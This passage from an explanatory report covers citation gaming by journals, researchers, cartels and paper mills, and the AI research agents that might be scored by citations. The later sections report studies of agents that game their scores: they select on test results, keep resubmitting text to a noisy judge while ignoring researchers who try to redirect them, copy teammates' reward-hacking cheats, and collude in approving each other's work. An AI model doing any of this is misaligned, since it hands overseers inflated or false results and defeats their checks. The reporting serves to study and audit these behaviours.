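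The rule also falls outside Wilhite and Fong's definition of coercion, because it pointed authors to particular papers and gave a reason for citing them. An author who has worked through a checklist has some reason to cite it. Mario Malički, a research-integrity specialist at Stanford, told Retraction Watch that he supported broad requirements to cite guidelines, since rankings could easily exclude such citations. He also thought it "very likely" that some journals gained prestige this way. Meho objected to requiring the citation even when it was irrelevant. A more specific problem is that the editor who enforced the rule had written several of the guidelines and ran the journal that received the citations.

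In 2024, 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in another sister title, the *International Journal of Surgery Case Reports*, cited Agha's work, as did 573 of the 1,207 papers in *Annals of Medicine and Surgery*. Citations from a sister journal to the *International Journal of Surgery* do not count as journal self-citations. If the 100 extra citations in the worked example had come from a sister journal, the impact factor would still have risen to 3.0, but the self-citation share would have fallen from 25 to 17 per cent (50 ÷ 300), and the score without self-citations would have risen from 1.5 to 2.5. Both simple checks would have made the journal look healthier. An auditor therefore needs to group journals by owner and editor, or agents by operator, before counting self-citations.

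Agha sold his publishing company to Wolters Kluwer in 2022 but stayed on as editor of several journals. In 2024 he launched a new publisher, Premier Science, and published new editions of the guidelines there. A 2025 Premier Science guideline on reporting the use of AI had about 2,300 citations in Google Scholar, nearly all from the journals that Wolters Kluwer now owned. The publisher later told Retraction Watch (2026) that it did not currently require authors to use or cite that guideline.

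Editors can also use their control over acceptance to obtain things other than citations. In 2022, some authors were told by email that their papers could not progress without an entry in the Research Registry, a database that Agha had founded and that charged £99 per study. One group had to register a review there even though it had already registered the review in a free database. Agha did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment.

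By April 2026 Wolters Kluwer had dropped the citation requirement from the *International Journal of Surgery*'s instructions. The publisher said the journals had previously asked authors to cite every guideline they used, whoever had written it. Authors still had to follow the guidelines, and some of these contained their own citation requirements. Meho expected the effect on impact factors to fade slowly, partly because firm editorial advice can influence authors even without a formal rule.

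Clarivate had already put six of the journals on hold on 19 March 2026, a week after the first investigation appeared, as Retraction Watch later reported. While a journal is on hold, Clarivate reassesses it and adds none of its new papers to the Web of Science. A hold differs from suppression, in which Clarivate withholds a journal's impact factor because its citation pattern is anomalous. In its notice, Clarivate mentioned concerns about "the quality of the content", and a spokesperson declined to give details, so it is unclear whether the citation rule was the reason. About 85 per cent of journals put on hold eventually lose their place in the index.

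### Self-citation under Italy's promotion rules

Authors can raise their own citation counts without power over anyone else, because they write their own reference lists. A 2010 law gave Italian academics a strong reason to do so by requiring national accreditation for promotion to associate or full professor. In the sciences, candidates generally had to pass thresholds on at least two of three measures (journal articles, citations and the h-index). The first thresholds, in 2012, were the median scores of people who already held the rank, and self-citations counted.

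Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a response across the whole country. They defined a measure called inwardness:

inwardness = (citations from papers that share a country with the cited paper ÷ all citations to the country's papers) × 100.

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6 per cent for papers published in 2000 to 30.7 per cent for those published in 2016. Most of the rise came after 2008, when Italy gained 8.3 percentage points while the average for the G10 (eleven rich countries, including Italy) rose by 4.0. Italy had the largest increase of the group in 23 of 27 subject areas.

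Baccini and colleagues worked by elimination. International collaboration raises inwardness, because a paper with Italian and French authors shares a country with every later paper from either country, but Italy's collaboration rate stayed comparatively low. Narrower research topics could also have raised inwardness, but Baccini's team thought it implausible that Italian researchers in most fields had narrowed their topics at the same time. They concluded that strategic self-citation and groups of colleagues citing one another were the "most likely explanation".

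The acceleration began around 2010, before the first accreditation round, but this is consistent with the explanation because the measure uses the year of the cited paper. Anyone who began self-citing in 2012 would have cited papers from the previous few years.

A more serious problem is that the 23 subject areas include the arts and humanities and the social sciences, where accreditation mostly did not depend on citations, so the rules can't directly explain a rise there. Baccini and colleagues urge caution about these two areas because their database has poor coverage of Italian work in them, but the pattern could still have a cause that affected Italian research as a whole.

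Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, make this objection and several others. When an American paper with no Italian authors cites joint Italian and American work, inwardness counts the citation as an Italian self-citation. The ratio can also rise while self-citations fall, if citations from abroad fall faster. The study they criticize also did not adjust statistically for other differences between countries.

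A smaller study comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules. For *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (2019), Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. They summarise the research in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*. Accreditation depended partly on citations for scientists in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, but not for those in applied economics, who served as the comparison group.

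In managerial engineering, assistant professors' self-citations rose by 0.85 per article between 2011 and 2014, from roughly 0.5 to 1.3, an increase of 179 per cent. Full professors in the same field, who needed no further promotion, increased theirs by 43 per cent. Assistant professors' self-citations rose by 73 per cent in psychiatry and 33 per cent in genetics, and in all three fields the growth was stronger among less-cited scientists. Seeber and colleagues found no significant increase in applied economics. The increases were therefore largest among people with the most to gain, as would be expected from gaming but not from a general change in citing habits. Abramo and colleagues accept that the method was rigorous but argue that three fields are too few to support a conclusion about Italian science.

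Abramo and colleagues studied 15,037 professors in fields where the citation thresholds applied. Self-citations per publication rose by about 15 per cent, from an average of 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. After adjusting for how many earlier papers each professor could cite, the number of co-authors, international collaboration and specialisation, they put the rise at 9.5 per cent, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers. The increase appeared in all disciplines and ranks, with very few extreme cases, and its size depended on how much the professor still had to gain from accreditation.

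This is probably the best estimate of the average change, but the 9.5 per cent may include a trend that would have happened without citation thresholds, since every professor in the study worked in a field that had them. Abramo and colleagues also point out that a rise need not be gaming, because authors who know that citations count may take more care to cite their own relevant work.

In *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019), D'Antuono and Ciavarella dispute that there was a problem. They compared about 2,000 Italians with other scientists in a database of the world's 100,000 most cited, and concluded that Italian self-citation was not a significant problem in this group. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because scientists with that many citations could pass the thresholds without extra self-citations, and Seeber and colleagues found that self-citation grew most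 among people with fewer citations.

The database counts any citation between two papers that share an author as a self-citation, so a researcher can appear to self-cite heavily because of a prolific co-author. Abramo and colleagues checked one Italian researcher whose self-citation rate in the database was 92 per cent, and found that fewer than 25 per cent of the citations were the researcher's own. An auditor of agents would also have to choose how to define self-citation if several agents shared the credit for a paper.

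Seeber and colleagues recommend excluding self-citations from the totals. This would remove the direct gain from self-citing, but perhaps not the whole gain. Abramo and colleagues cite a 2007 study of Norwegian scientists by Fowler and Aksnes, which estimated that each self-citation was followed by about three additional citations from other people within five years. Excluding self-citations would also not affect colleagues who agree to cite one another, because they don't need to self-cite at an unusual rate.

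## How citations are traded and sold

In bibliometrics, a citation cartel is a group whose members agree to cite one another. Reference lists don't record agreements, so proving that a cartel exists usually takes a confession, a leaked message or a record of who reviewed whose papers. Citation stacking is a concentrated flow of citations from one journal (the donor) to another (the recipient) that distorts the recipient's impact factor. Anyone with the citation data can count these citations.

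Stacking can happen without a cartel. An editor can write a review full of references to his own journal and publish it in another journal whose editors may not have agreed to trade citations. Two journals in the same narrow specialty may also cite each other heavily simply because their authors read the same work.

A large enough cartel, however, can spread its citations so that no member cites another unusually often. Suppose ten researchers publish five papers each a year, and every paper cites one paper by each of the other nine. Each member gains 9 × 5 = 45 citations a year but only five from any one colleague, which is ordinary among people who work on the same subject.

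### Stacking between journals

In 2012 Phil Davis, who writes about scholarly publishing, described an early case. In 2010 *Medical Science Monitor* had published a review with 490 references, 445 of them to papers published in *Cell Transplantation* in 2008 and 2009. A second review, in *The Scientific World Journal*, had 124 references, 96 of them to *Cell Transplantation* papers from the same two years. Editors of *Cell Transplantation* co-wrote both reviews.

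The 2010 impact factor, published in 2011, was based on citations to papers from those two years, and the two reviews together supplied 541 of them. A journal that published 250 articles and reviews in those years would gain 541 ÷ 250 = 2.2 points, and none of the 541 would count as a self-citation. Anyone who opened the first review could still easily see the pattern, because 91 per cent of its references were to one journal.

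From 2009, the editors of several Brazilian medical journals published articles that had hundreds of references to papers in one another's journals but avoided citing the journal they appeared in. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published impact factors, suppressed those of four of the journals for citation stacking. The editor of one of them, *Clinics*, openly said the aim was to raise the journals' impact factors. Brazil's agency for graduate education judged university programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals their researchers published in, so Brazilian researchers had a reason to send their best work to journals abroad.

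Thomson Reuters could identify the stacking from citation counts alone. The public knows that there was also an agreement because an editor described it.

### An alleged ring of co-authors

Individual researchers can also form groups, which are harder to tell from ordinary collaboration. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026) summarises the allegations against Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang A&F University in China. Gadekallu published more than 440 articles in ten years with more than 1,000 co-authors, and by 2025 those articles had over 23,000 citations. In 2023 he published an article every four days.

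These totals alone don't show that anyone traded citations. Even if all those citations had come from co-authors, each co-author would have supplied about 23 over a decade, and many honest collaborators cite one another that often.

The stronger evidence concerns peer review. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, examined the editors' names that publishers publish with articles. She concluded that Gadekallu and his co-authors worked as reviewers and editors, passed review assignments among themselves, and insisted that authors cite the group's work. If she is right, the group combined a cartel with the coercion that journal editors practise, because its members could collect citations from one another and from outside authors. Gadekallu has said that he "categorically" denies any coordination, pressure or exchange over citations.

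Some groups rely on a broker instead of friendship. For Better Science's *The citation payola* (2025) quotes a description of agents who run citation pools as a business. Authors cite papers by other groups in the pool, and the agent later arranges for different groups to cite theirs. In the example, the agent promises 30 citations over the next year. Members need not know one another or be cited by the people they cite, so a test for pairs of authors who cite each other would miss many of these exchanges.

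### What $300 bought

Researchers had long suspected that some people bought citations. Emails offering money for references had circulated, but they could have been scams. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether citations were for sale by buying some.

The researchers chose Google Scholar, a free search engine that also shows academics' citation counts, because committees seem to use it. They emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities, and 574 replied. Most respondents said they considered citation counts when judging candidates, and over 60 per cent of those who did took the counts mainly from Google Scholar. These percentages are rough because fewer than 2 per cent of the academics replied.

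Ibrahim and colleagues then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles by starting from two of their own and following the co-author lists. They looked for people with at least 200 citations and 10 publications whose citations had risen tenfold in a single year, with that year accounting for at least a quarter of their total. This left 1,016 authors. Papers citing one of these authors rarely cited more than three of that author's works. The team examined by hand the 114 authors who had received 18 or more citations from a single paper, and selected five of the most extreme for close study.

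The team matched each of the five suspicious authors with an author who had a similar field, career length, and number of publications and citations. In their peak year, 96 per cent of the suspicious authors' citations did not appear in Scopus, a database that selects the journals it covers, compared with 43 per cent for the matches. The team also examined the ten papers that cited each author most. Of the 50 papers that cited the suspicious authors, 18 listed the author's works in the bibliography but never mentioned any of them in the text. One two-page paper had a single reference in its text but listed 29 works by the same suspicious author in its bibliography.

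The reference lists were also strangely uniform. For one of the five, all ten papers cited the same 45 works. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a scientist who received 45 citations from each of 45 papers, or 2,025 citations, in one year. If all 45 papers cited the same 45 works, each work would have exactly 45 citations, and the scientist would reach an h-index of 45 with the fewest possible citations. Real readers would almost never distribute their citations so evenly, since a few papers usually attract far more than the rest.

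The five authors show what extreme manipulation looks like, but not how common it is. The team selected them for being extreme, and its filters would miss anyone who bought citations gradually or in small numbers.

For the purchase, the team invented a scientist at an invented university. They used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news under the scientist's name and posted them on three preprint servers (sites similar to arXiv). The papers cited only one another and, in some cases, nonexistent works by the same scientist. Google Scholar counted all of these citations, and the scientist's profile showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19. This made the scientist the 36th most cited person on Google Scholar under the label "Fake News". One server later deleted the papers, but Google Scholar kept the citations.

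A fabricated reference can benefit a human manipulator if the database creates an entry for any work it finds in a reference list and credits the supposed author. An operator who lets agents earn citation credit should therefore check that both the citing and cited papers exist.

The team found a business that offered to boost citations by following up on some of the papers that cited one suspicious author. The business charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The team bought 50 for the invented scientist and supplied 10 of the 20 papers to be cited. Four papers containing the purchased citations appeared after 33 days, and a fifth after 40. An h-index of 12, the top of Hirsch's range for tenure, requires at least 12 × 12 = 144 citations. One package of each size would cover that for $800.

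The business was a citation mill, which sold citations placed in papers. The five papers served other customers too. One author received 23 identical citations from three of them, and another received 18 from all five. The text of two papers mentioned none of the works in their bibliographies, and the text of the other three left out 69 to 90 per cent. Four of the five discussed the politics of fake news but appeared consecutively in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. The team checked everything else the journal published in the first half of 2023 and found 11 authors whose work appeared in similar blocks of references.

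A single purchase proves that citations are for sale, but it doesn't show how many people buy them. Others had suspected that paper mills, which sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to people who want publications, also sell citations. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist at Grenoble Alpes University, points out in a report on NYU's website that paper mills can insert citations into the papers they sell.

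A citation network alone cannot establish that money changed hands, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. They argue that it can reveal a cartel, because a cartel is defined by the shape of the network. This is too optimistic, since a dense group of authors who cite one another may have an agreement or may just share a subject, and the network looks much the same in both cases. Their own discovery of a purchase also began with a pattern, as they found the seller only after noticing identical blocks of references.

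### Fake authors and real beneficiaries

An auditor should not assume that the person who gains from a citation arranged it, as a more recent case shows. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked who had recently cited her and opened an article on SSRN, Elsevier's preprint server. It was a reworded version of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The six listed authors did not exist, though three had the same university affiliations as the real authors. Liebel thought the text read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the paper and change nothing else.

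The motive was clear from the reference list, which included many works unrelated to the article. A researcher at Inner Mongolia University in China gained the most from it. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* notes that the original preprint was about people's misconceptions of AI programming assistants. One of the researcher's most cited works, however, was a 2025 conference paper on designing catalysts.

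Liebel looked up the 91 citations that the conference paper then had. Four came from papers published by two large computing societies, and the rest were mainly on preprint servers. He found 15 fake articles on SSRN that cited it. He then searched for distinctive terms that a language model would probably leave unchanged, and so found the real papers that the fake ones had copied. He also opened the arXiv articles that supposedly cited the conference paper, but found no reference to it in any of them. Google Scholar may have made a mistake, or someone may have changed the articles after Google Scholar indexed them.

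The researcher at Inner Mongolia University denied any part in the scheme. He said he had noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his profile and asked the servers to remove the articles. He suspected that someone with the same name had impersonated him. The first fake article also often cited a postgraduate student at the University of Sydney, who denied involvement and asked SSRN to remove the article. SSRN has since removed all 15 articles.

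Nobody has established who uploaded them. The most obvious suspects are people who wanted the citations or a business they had paid, but Liebel and Baltes acknowledge that someone could use the same method to discredit a colleague. A seller might also add references to people who aren't customers to make the customers stand out less, though there is no evidence that this happened here. An excess of citations can identify the recipient, but identifying the person responsible requires other evidence, such as upload records or payments.

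The same problem would arise in a shared archive for AI agents. If the operator automatically penalised any agent that received suspicious citations, a competing agent could gain by citing its rivals in suspicious ways.

### Cancer papers with many citations and few readers

Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleagues looked for the effect of paper mills on a whole field. They posted their study as a preprint in May 2026, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published it by October. A Chinese news report on the preprint, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), describes the design.

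The team used a language model to score 33,159 papers for their resemblance to retracted papers from paper mills. The papers were published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact journals of molecular oncology, the study of cancer at the level of genes and proteins. The model flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3 per cent, with at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*. It appears to be the model described in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026), which classifies papers by their titles and abstracts.

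Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers received 50 to 100 per cent more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, yet had fewer readers and online accesses. The difference in citations was largest in the first few years and then shrank, so much of the excess fell in the period that counts towards a journal's impact factor.

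Flagged papers also tended to cite other flagged papers. Barnett believes that mills cite their own earlier products, so that a dishonest researcher who buys a paper gets citations as part of the deal. In two of the journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, 57 per cent of all citations came from flagged papers. The team estimated that flagged papers raised the second journal's two-year citation rate, a measure similar to an impact factor, by 10 to 21 per cent each year. BMC, which publishes both journals, said it was reviewing the findings.

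Adam Day, the founder of the research-data company Clear Skies, objected that the tool can mistake genuine papers for products of a mill. If, hypothetically, it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine papers, about 1,500 of the 4,085 would be genuine. Barnett replied that the set probably contains some genuine research, but that the sample is too large for this to change the overall trend.

That reply is only partly convincing. Random errors would make the flagged group more like the rest, so the measured difference would be smaller than the real one. But a larger sample does not correct systematic errors. A tool that reads titles and abstracts may flag genuine papers because they deal with the same genes and use the same stock phrases as mill papers. Papers on one topic naturally cite one another, and a fashionable topic attracts more citations, so these mistaken flags could account for some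 of the clustering and some of the extra citations.

Comparing citations with readership strengthens the case, because a fashionable topic should attract readers as well as citations. If many people cite a paper but few open it, some of them probably never read it. Less suspiciously, they may have read it through a service the study did not count, or copied the reference from someone else's list. But these explanations could account for the gap only if they affected flagged papers more than others.

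An auditor of research agents could make this comparison more directly, because a pipeline can record every document an agent opens, while a journal can only estimate who has read a paper. The auditor could list the papers each agent cited without opening and see whether the same few keep appearing. This check would work best if it didn't affect the agent's score, since an agent trained to pass it could learn to open papers it has no use for.

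### When a citing paper costs almost nothing

Citations have to appear in papers, and for most of the history of citation manipulation, papers took months to write. This limited how many citations one person could produce alone. Anyone who wanted more had to get them into other people's papers through pressure, exchange or payment.

Language models have removed much of this limit, especially since a paper that exists only to carry references doesn't have to be good. The invented scientist's 20 papers and the articles that copied work by O'Brien and others were of this kind. The people behind them didn't need real co-authors or partners, which also made the arrangement safer. People recruited into a cartel may refuse, fail to cite the others in return, or talk about it later, as the editor of *Clinics* did.

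The trade began before ChatGPT made papers easier to write. Most of the cancer papers that Barnett's team examined appeared before its release, and paper mills were already growing quickly. The ASCO Post's *How the Proliferation of Fraudulent Scientific Papers Is Threatening the Integrity* reports an estimate that the number of fraudulent papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers doubles every 15. Over six years, that would mean 16 times as many fraudulent papers but only about a third more papers overall. The estimate can only cover fraud that somebody has detected or suspected, so better detection may account for part of the growth.

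Lower writing costs will probably change the pattern that reveals the manipulation. The mill that Ibrahim and colleagues used put 50 citations into five papers, at $60 a paper, and sold space in the same papers to other customers. Putting many citations in each paper saved on writing and publishing costs, but it also produced the identical blocks of references that exposed the business. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a citation concentration index to detect authors who receive many citations from each of a few papers. A seller who could produce papers for free could avoid detection by the index by putting one purchased citation in each of 50 papers, among relevant references.

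Checking that references exist would not help much either, because purchased references usually point to real papers. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, describes citation mills as harder to identify than invented references because the mills' papers often look like normal scholarship at first glance.

The remaining difficulty is getting a fake paper counted. The invented scientist could not open an account on arXiv, which asks new users for an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from an existing user. Almost none of the suspicious authors' peak-year citations were in Scopus. A fake paper is harder to place in a selective database than on a server that accepts nearly anything. Selective databases can still be manipulated, since the mill offered citations in journals that Scopus covers and the flagged cancer papers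 appeared in leading journals.

Whoever runs an archive for AI agents decides how much a citation costs to produce. If agents can create new identities and upload as many papers as they like, a citation is worth no more than the few cents of computing that produced it. Limiting uploads would bring back some of the scarcity that human authors face. Counting citations by the operator of the citing agents, instead of by paper, would also help, because a thousand papers from one operator would then add no more to a recipient's score than a single paper.

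## What research agents have been seen to do for a score

No published case of AI agents trading citations has come to light. This is only weakly reassuring, because few agents have worked in settings where they would gain from trading citations. Most repositories for agents' papers rely on signals other than citations. ASCollab does count citations, but its developers don't report whether the counts changed how its agents behaved.

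Researchers have seen agents invent references, select flattering results, copy one another's cheating and approve work without the required evidence. Only the first involves citations, but all four show what agents do when raising a score is easier than improving the work.

### Inventing references

Naboulsi used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine to test whether training had rewarded models for inventing references. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had a real source that few people had cited, and a third had no correct source. If reward was the cause, Naboulsi expected later stages of training to make models invent references more often, with the largest increase for the obscure sources, where a model can rarely recall the right answer and an invented one looks just as good.

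The main test used 12 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, four from each of three model families. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three later versions from successive stages of post-training. On the questions with obscure sources, the share of answers containing an invented reference rose from 4.8 per cent for the base models to 56.7 per cent for the final versions.

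Some of that rise occurred because the final versions cited sources more often. They gave at least one citation in 76 to 84 per cent of their answers, compared with 5 to 21 per cent for the base models, so they had more chances to invent one. The prediction about obscure sources also failed, because invented references increased about as steeply for well-known ones. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints to make the test more sensitive, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

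Reward also can't have directly caused most of the increase, which had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In that first stage of post-training, a model learns to imitate example answers, without a reward.

Changing the prompt gave a clearer result because it compared each model with itself. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the post-trained models' fabrication rate rose from 34.2 to 73.7 per cent, while the base models' rate fell from 9.0 to 0.8 per cent. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Adding the three extra checkpoints reduced this difference to 41.5 points, partly because the only base model among them also fabricated more references when asked for citations.

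Longer answers have more room for references, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models invented references 28.4 points less often with that prompt than with the one that asked for citations. Length alone therefore can't explain the effect, although the models may have invented references simply because the prompt asked for citations.

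Naboulsi then tested whether a scorer that never checked if cited works existed would favour the models that invented more of them. The scorer, a simple preference model, judged answers by the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It preferred the final version of a model to the base version in 86 per cent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 51.6 per cent, close to chance. Its preference depended on the number of citations, and their formatting and plausibility made almost no difference.

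This is Naboulsi's closest result to citation inflation. An agent facing such a scorer would gain by adding references, and real but irrelevant ones would work as well as invented ones. But the experiment shows only that the scorer would reward padding, not that a scorer of this kind trained the models to pad, so Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is still "possibly, but not proven". The models were also fairly small, with public weights, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

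Agents that write whole papers have invented references too. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that sometimes added nonexistent papers to its bibliography file while revising a paper. In response, the developers made the system fetch every new reference from Semantic Scholar. They also had to tell the agent to use only the verified file, because it sometimes created a second bibliography file and cited from that instead. Nothing suggests that the agent tried to avoid the check, but an auditor who inspected only the verified file would have missed the references in the second file.

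Agents do not always pad their reference lists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two papers, each with fewer references than the corresponding human-written paper. The agents began with more marketable claims but later replaced them with negative results, which surprised the researchers. Two papers are too few to establish how often agents behave this way.

### Invented references in published papers

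Journals have published many invented references, though usually nobody knows whether a person or a model produced them. In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

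Fabricated references are quickly becoming more common in PubMed-indexed papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading.

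That timing suggests language models were the cause, but the audit could not confirm this. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team raised other possibilities, including paper mills and deliberate misconduct. The team also left out references without a PubMed identifier, and it measured how often its detections were right but not how many fabrications it missed, so the true number could be considerably higher.

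Invalid citations may be more common in computer science than in biomedicine. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences, and confirmed by hand that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 1.07 per cent of the papers, about ten times the share in the biomedical audit, although the two teams used different methods. Peer review seems to be a weak safeguard, since 76.7 per cent of the reviewers they surveyed did not check references thoroughly.

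A fabricated reference raises nobody's citation count unless a database creates an entry for the nonexistent work, as Google Scholar did for the invented scientist. Xu and colleagues call such entries phantom nodes in the citation graph, the network that databases build from reference lists. Models often put real researchers' names on invented papers, so those researchers could gain citations without knowing it.

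Counting fabricated references is a poor way to measure citation inflation, because a pipeline could pass the *Lancet* team's check even if half its references were to its own earlier papers.

### Selecting on the reported result

An automated pipeline can also inflate a score by producing several candidates and keeping the one that scores best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning projects from the idea to the finished paper. The tests used a newly invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the answers could not have been in the systems' training data.

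Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method by its training and validation results, and to use a separate test set only once, for the final measurement. Both systems have a scoring step that chooses which candidate project to report or develop further. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed only the test results, so that the best candidate appeared to have the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored the test set would have made the same choices after the reversal.

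| Candidate chosen | Test results | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | original | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation data | reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | original | 1.0% | 0% |
| Worst on training and validation data | reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

When the weakest candidate's test score looked best, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate about half the time. A paper based on that choice would overstate the method's accuracy.

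In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, which should have limited accuracy to about 80 or 70 per cent. Four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97 and 100 per cent. The system had used part of the dataset or made its own data, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention this. They blame internal feedback that favours quick solutions with high scores.

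Other results looked like gaming but probably weren't. When Agent Laboratory could choose which datasets to test its method on, it took the first four on the list 82 per cent of the time, regardless of their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, but only when the prompt showed the best previous score on each. Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no evidence that either one deliberately reported only the more favourable measure.

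The finished papers gave little sign of the faults. A language model that read only the papers detected faults with 51 per cent accuracy, when guessing would have scored 50. When it also read the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74 per cent, but it still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, and naturally occurring ones might be harder to find.

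This kind of selection would inflate predicted citations as easily as test accuracy. Suppose an agent writes five equally good abstracts, and a citation predictor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 citations. If the agent keeps the abstract with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 12 citations too high on average. With 100 equally good abstracts, it would be about 25 too high.

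This can happen without any intent to deceive in the pipeline. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath made a similar argument about human researchers in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016). In their model, laboratories that publish more are more likely to pass on their methods to new laboratories. Careless methods produce more publishable results, so carelessness spreads even if everyone is sincere. A developer who keeps only the agents with the most predicted citations could select for reference padding in the same way.

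### Resubmitting until the score rises

In The AI Scientist v2, the developers built the selection into the system. Agents have also found a similar method without help during automated alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

In one run in 2026, a group of Claude agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, and language models scored each version they submitted. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had concluded that the scores were noisy, so they kept submitting the same text in the hope of a lucky high score. The researchers tried to steer them back to the research, but the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

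The task may have encouraged this, because it told the agents which conclusion to argue for. But a second attempt with a different model went much the same way. One of its agents started gathering new data after a restart, then went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place on the leaderboard. A run on another task went far better after the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. With no more points to gain, they devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods.

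An agent scored by a citation predictor could do the same thing by rewording its abstract until the prediction rose. The blog-post runs resemble citation inflation more than the test-set results do, because the agents exploited a judge's opinion of a text. An operator could remove most of the benefit by counting an agent's average score instead of its best.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Manipulating citations as a group requires several participants, so it matters whether one agent's cheating spreads to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by getting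 past the faulty test anyway, usually by making their code return the answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw cheating code that the check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

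Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, a note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised its author reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, with 20 per cent of agents cheating after such a warning, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

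Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. In 12 networks of 256 agents each, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of that difference disappeared.

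Models also differed greatly. The figures above come mainly from GPT-5.6-luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

All of these tasks were programming problems. The faulty test could not be passed honestly, whereas a paper can get a good review and attract citations without padding, so the 94 per cent figure probably overstates how many agents would pad their references after seeing a padded paper accepted. However, the programming agents had an explicit rule against cheating. Few pipelines are likely to have such a clear rule about unnecessary references, so an agent might not treat padding as a violation.

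### Approving each other's work

Imitation isn't enough for a citation exchange, because each member must do something for the others. The closest experiment, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), had pairs of agents check code and then accept or reject each other's findings. An agent was allowed to accept only after receiving the other's complete log, but the message channel was too short to send one, so the rules permitted only rejection. Agents earned 10 points for correctly judging the other's work, and accepting was usually the correct judgement.

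Cahyono called an episode collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair from that point under different conditions. Cahyono did this with 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive.

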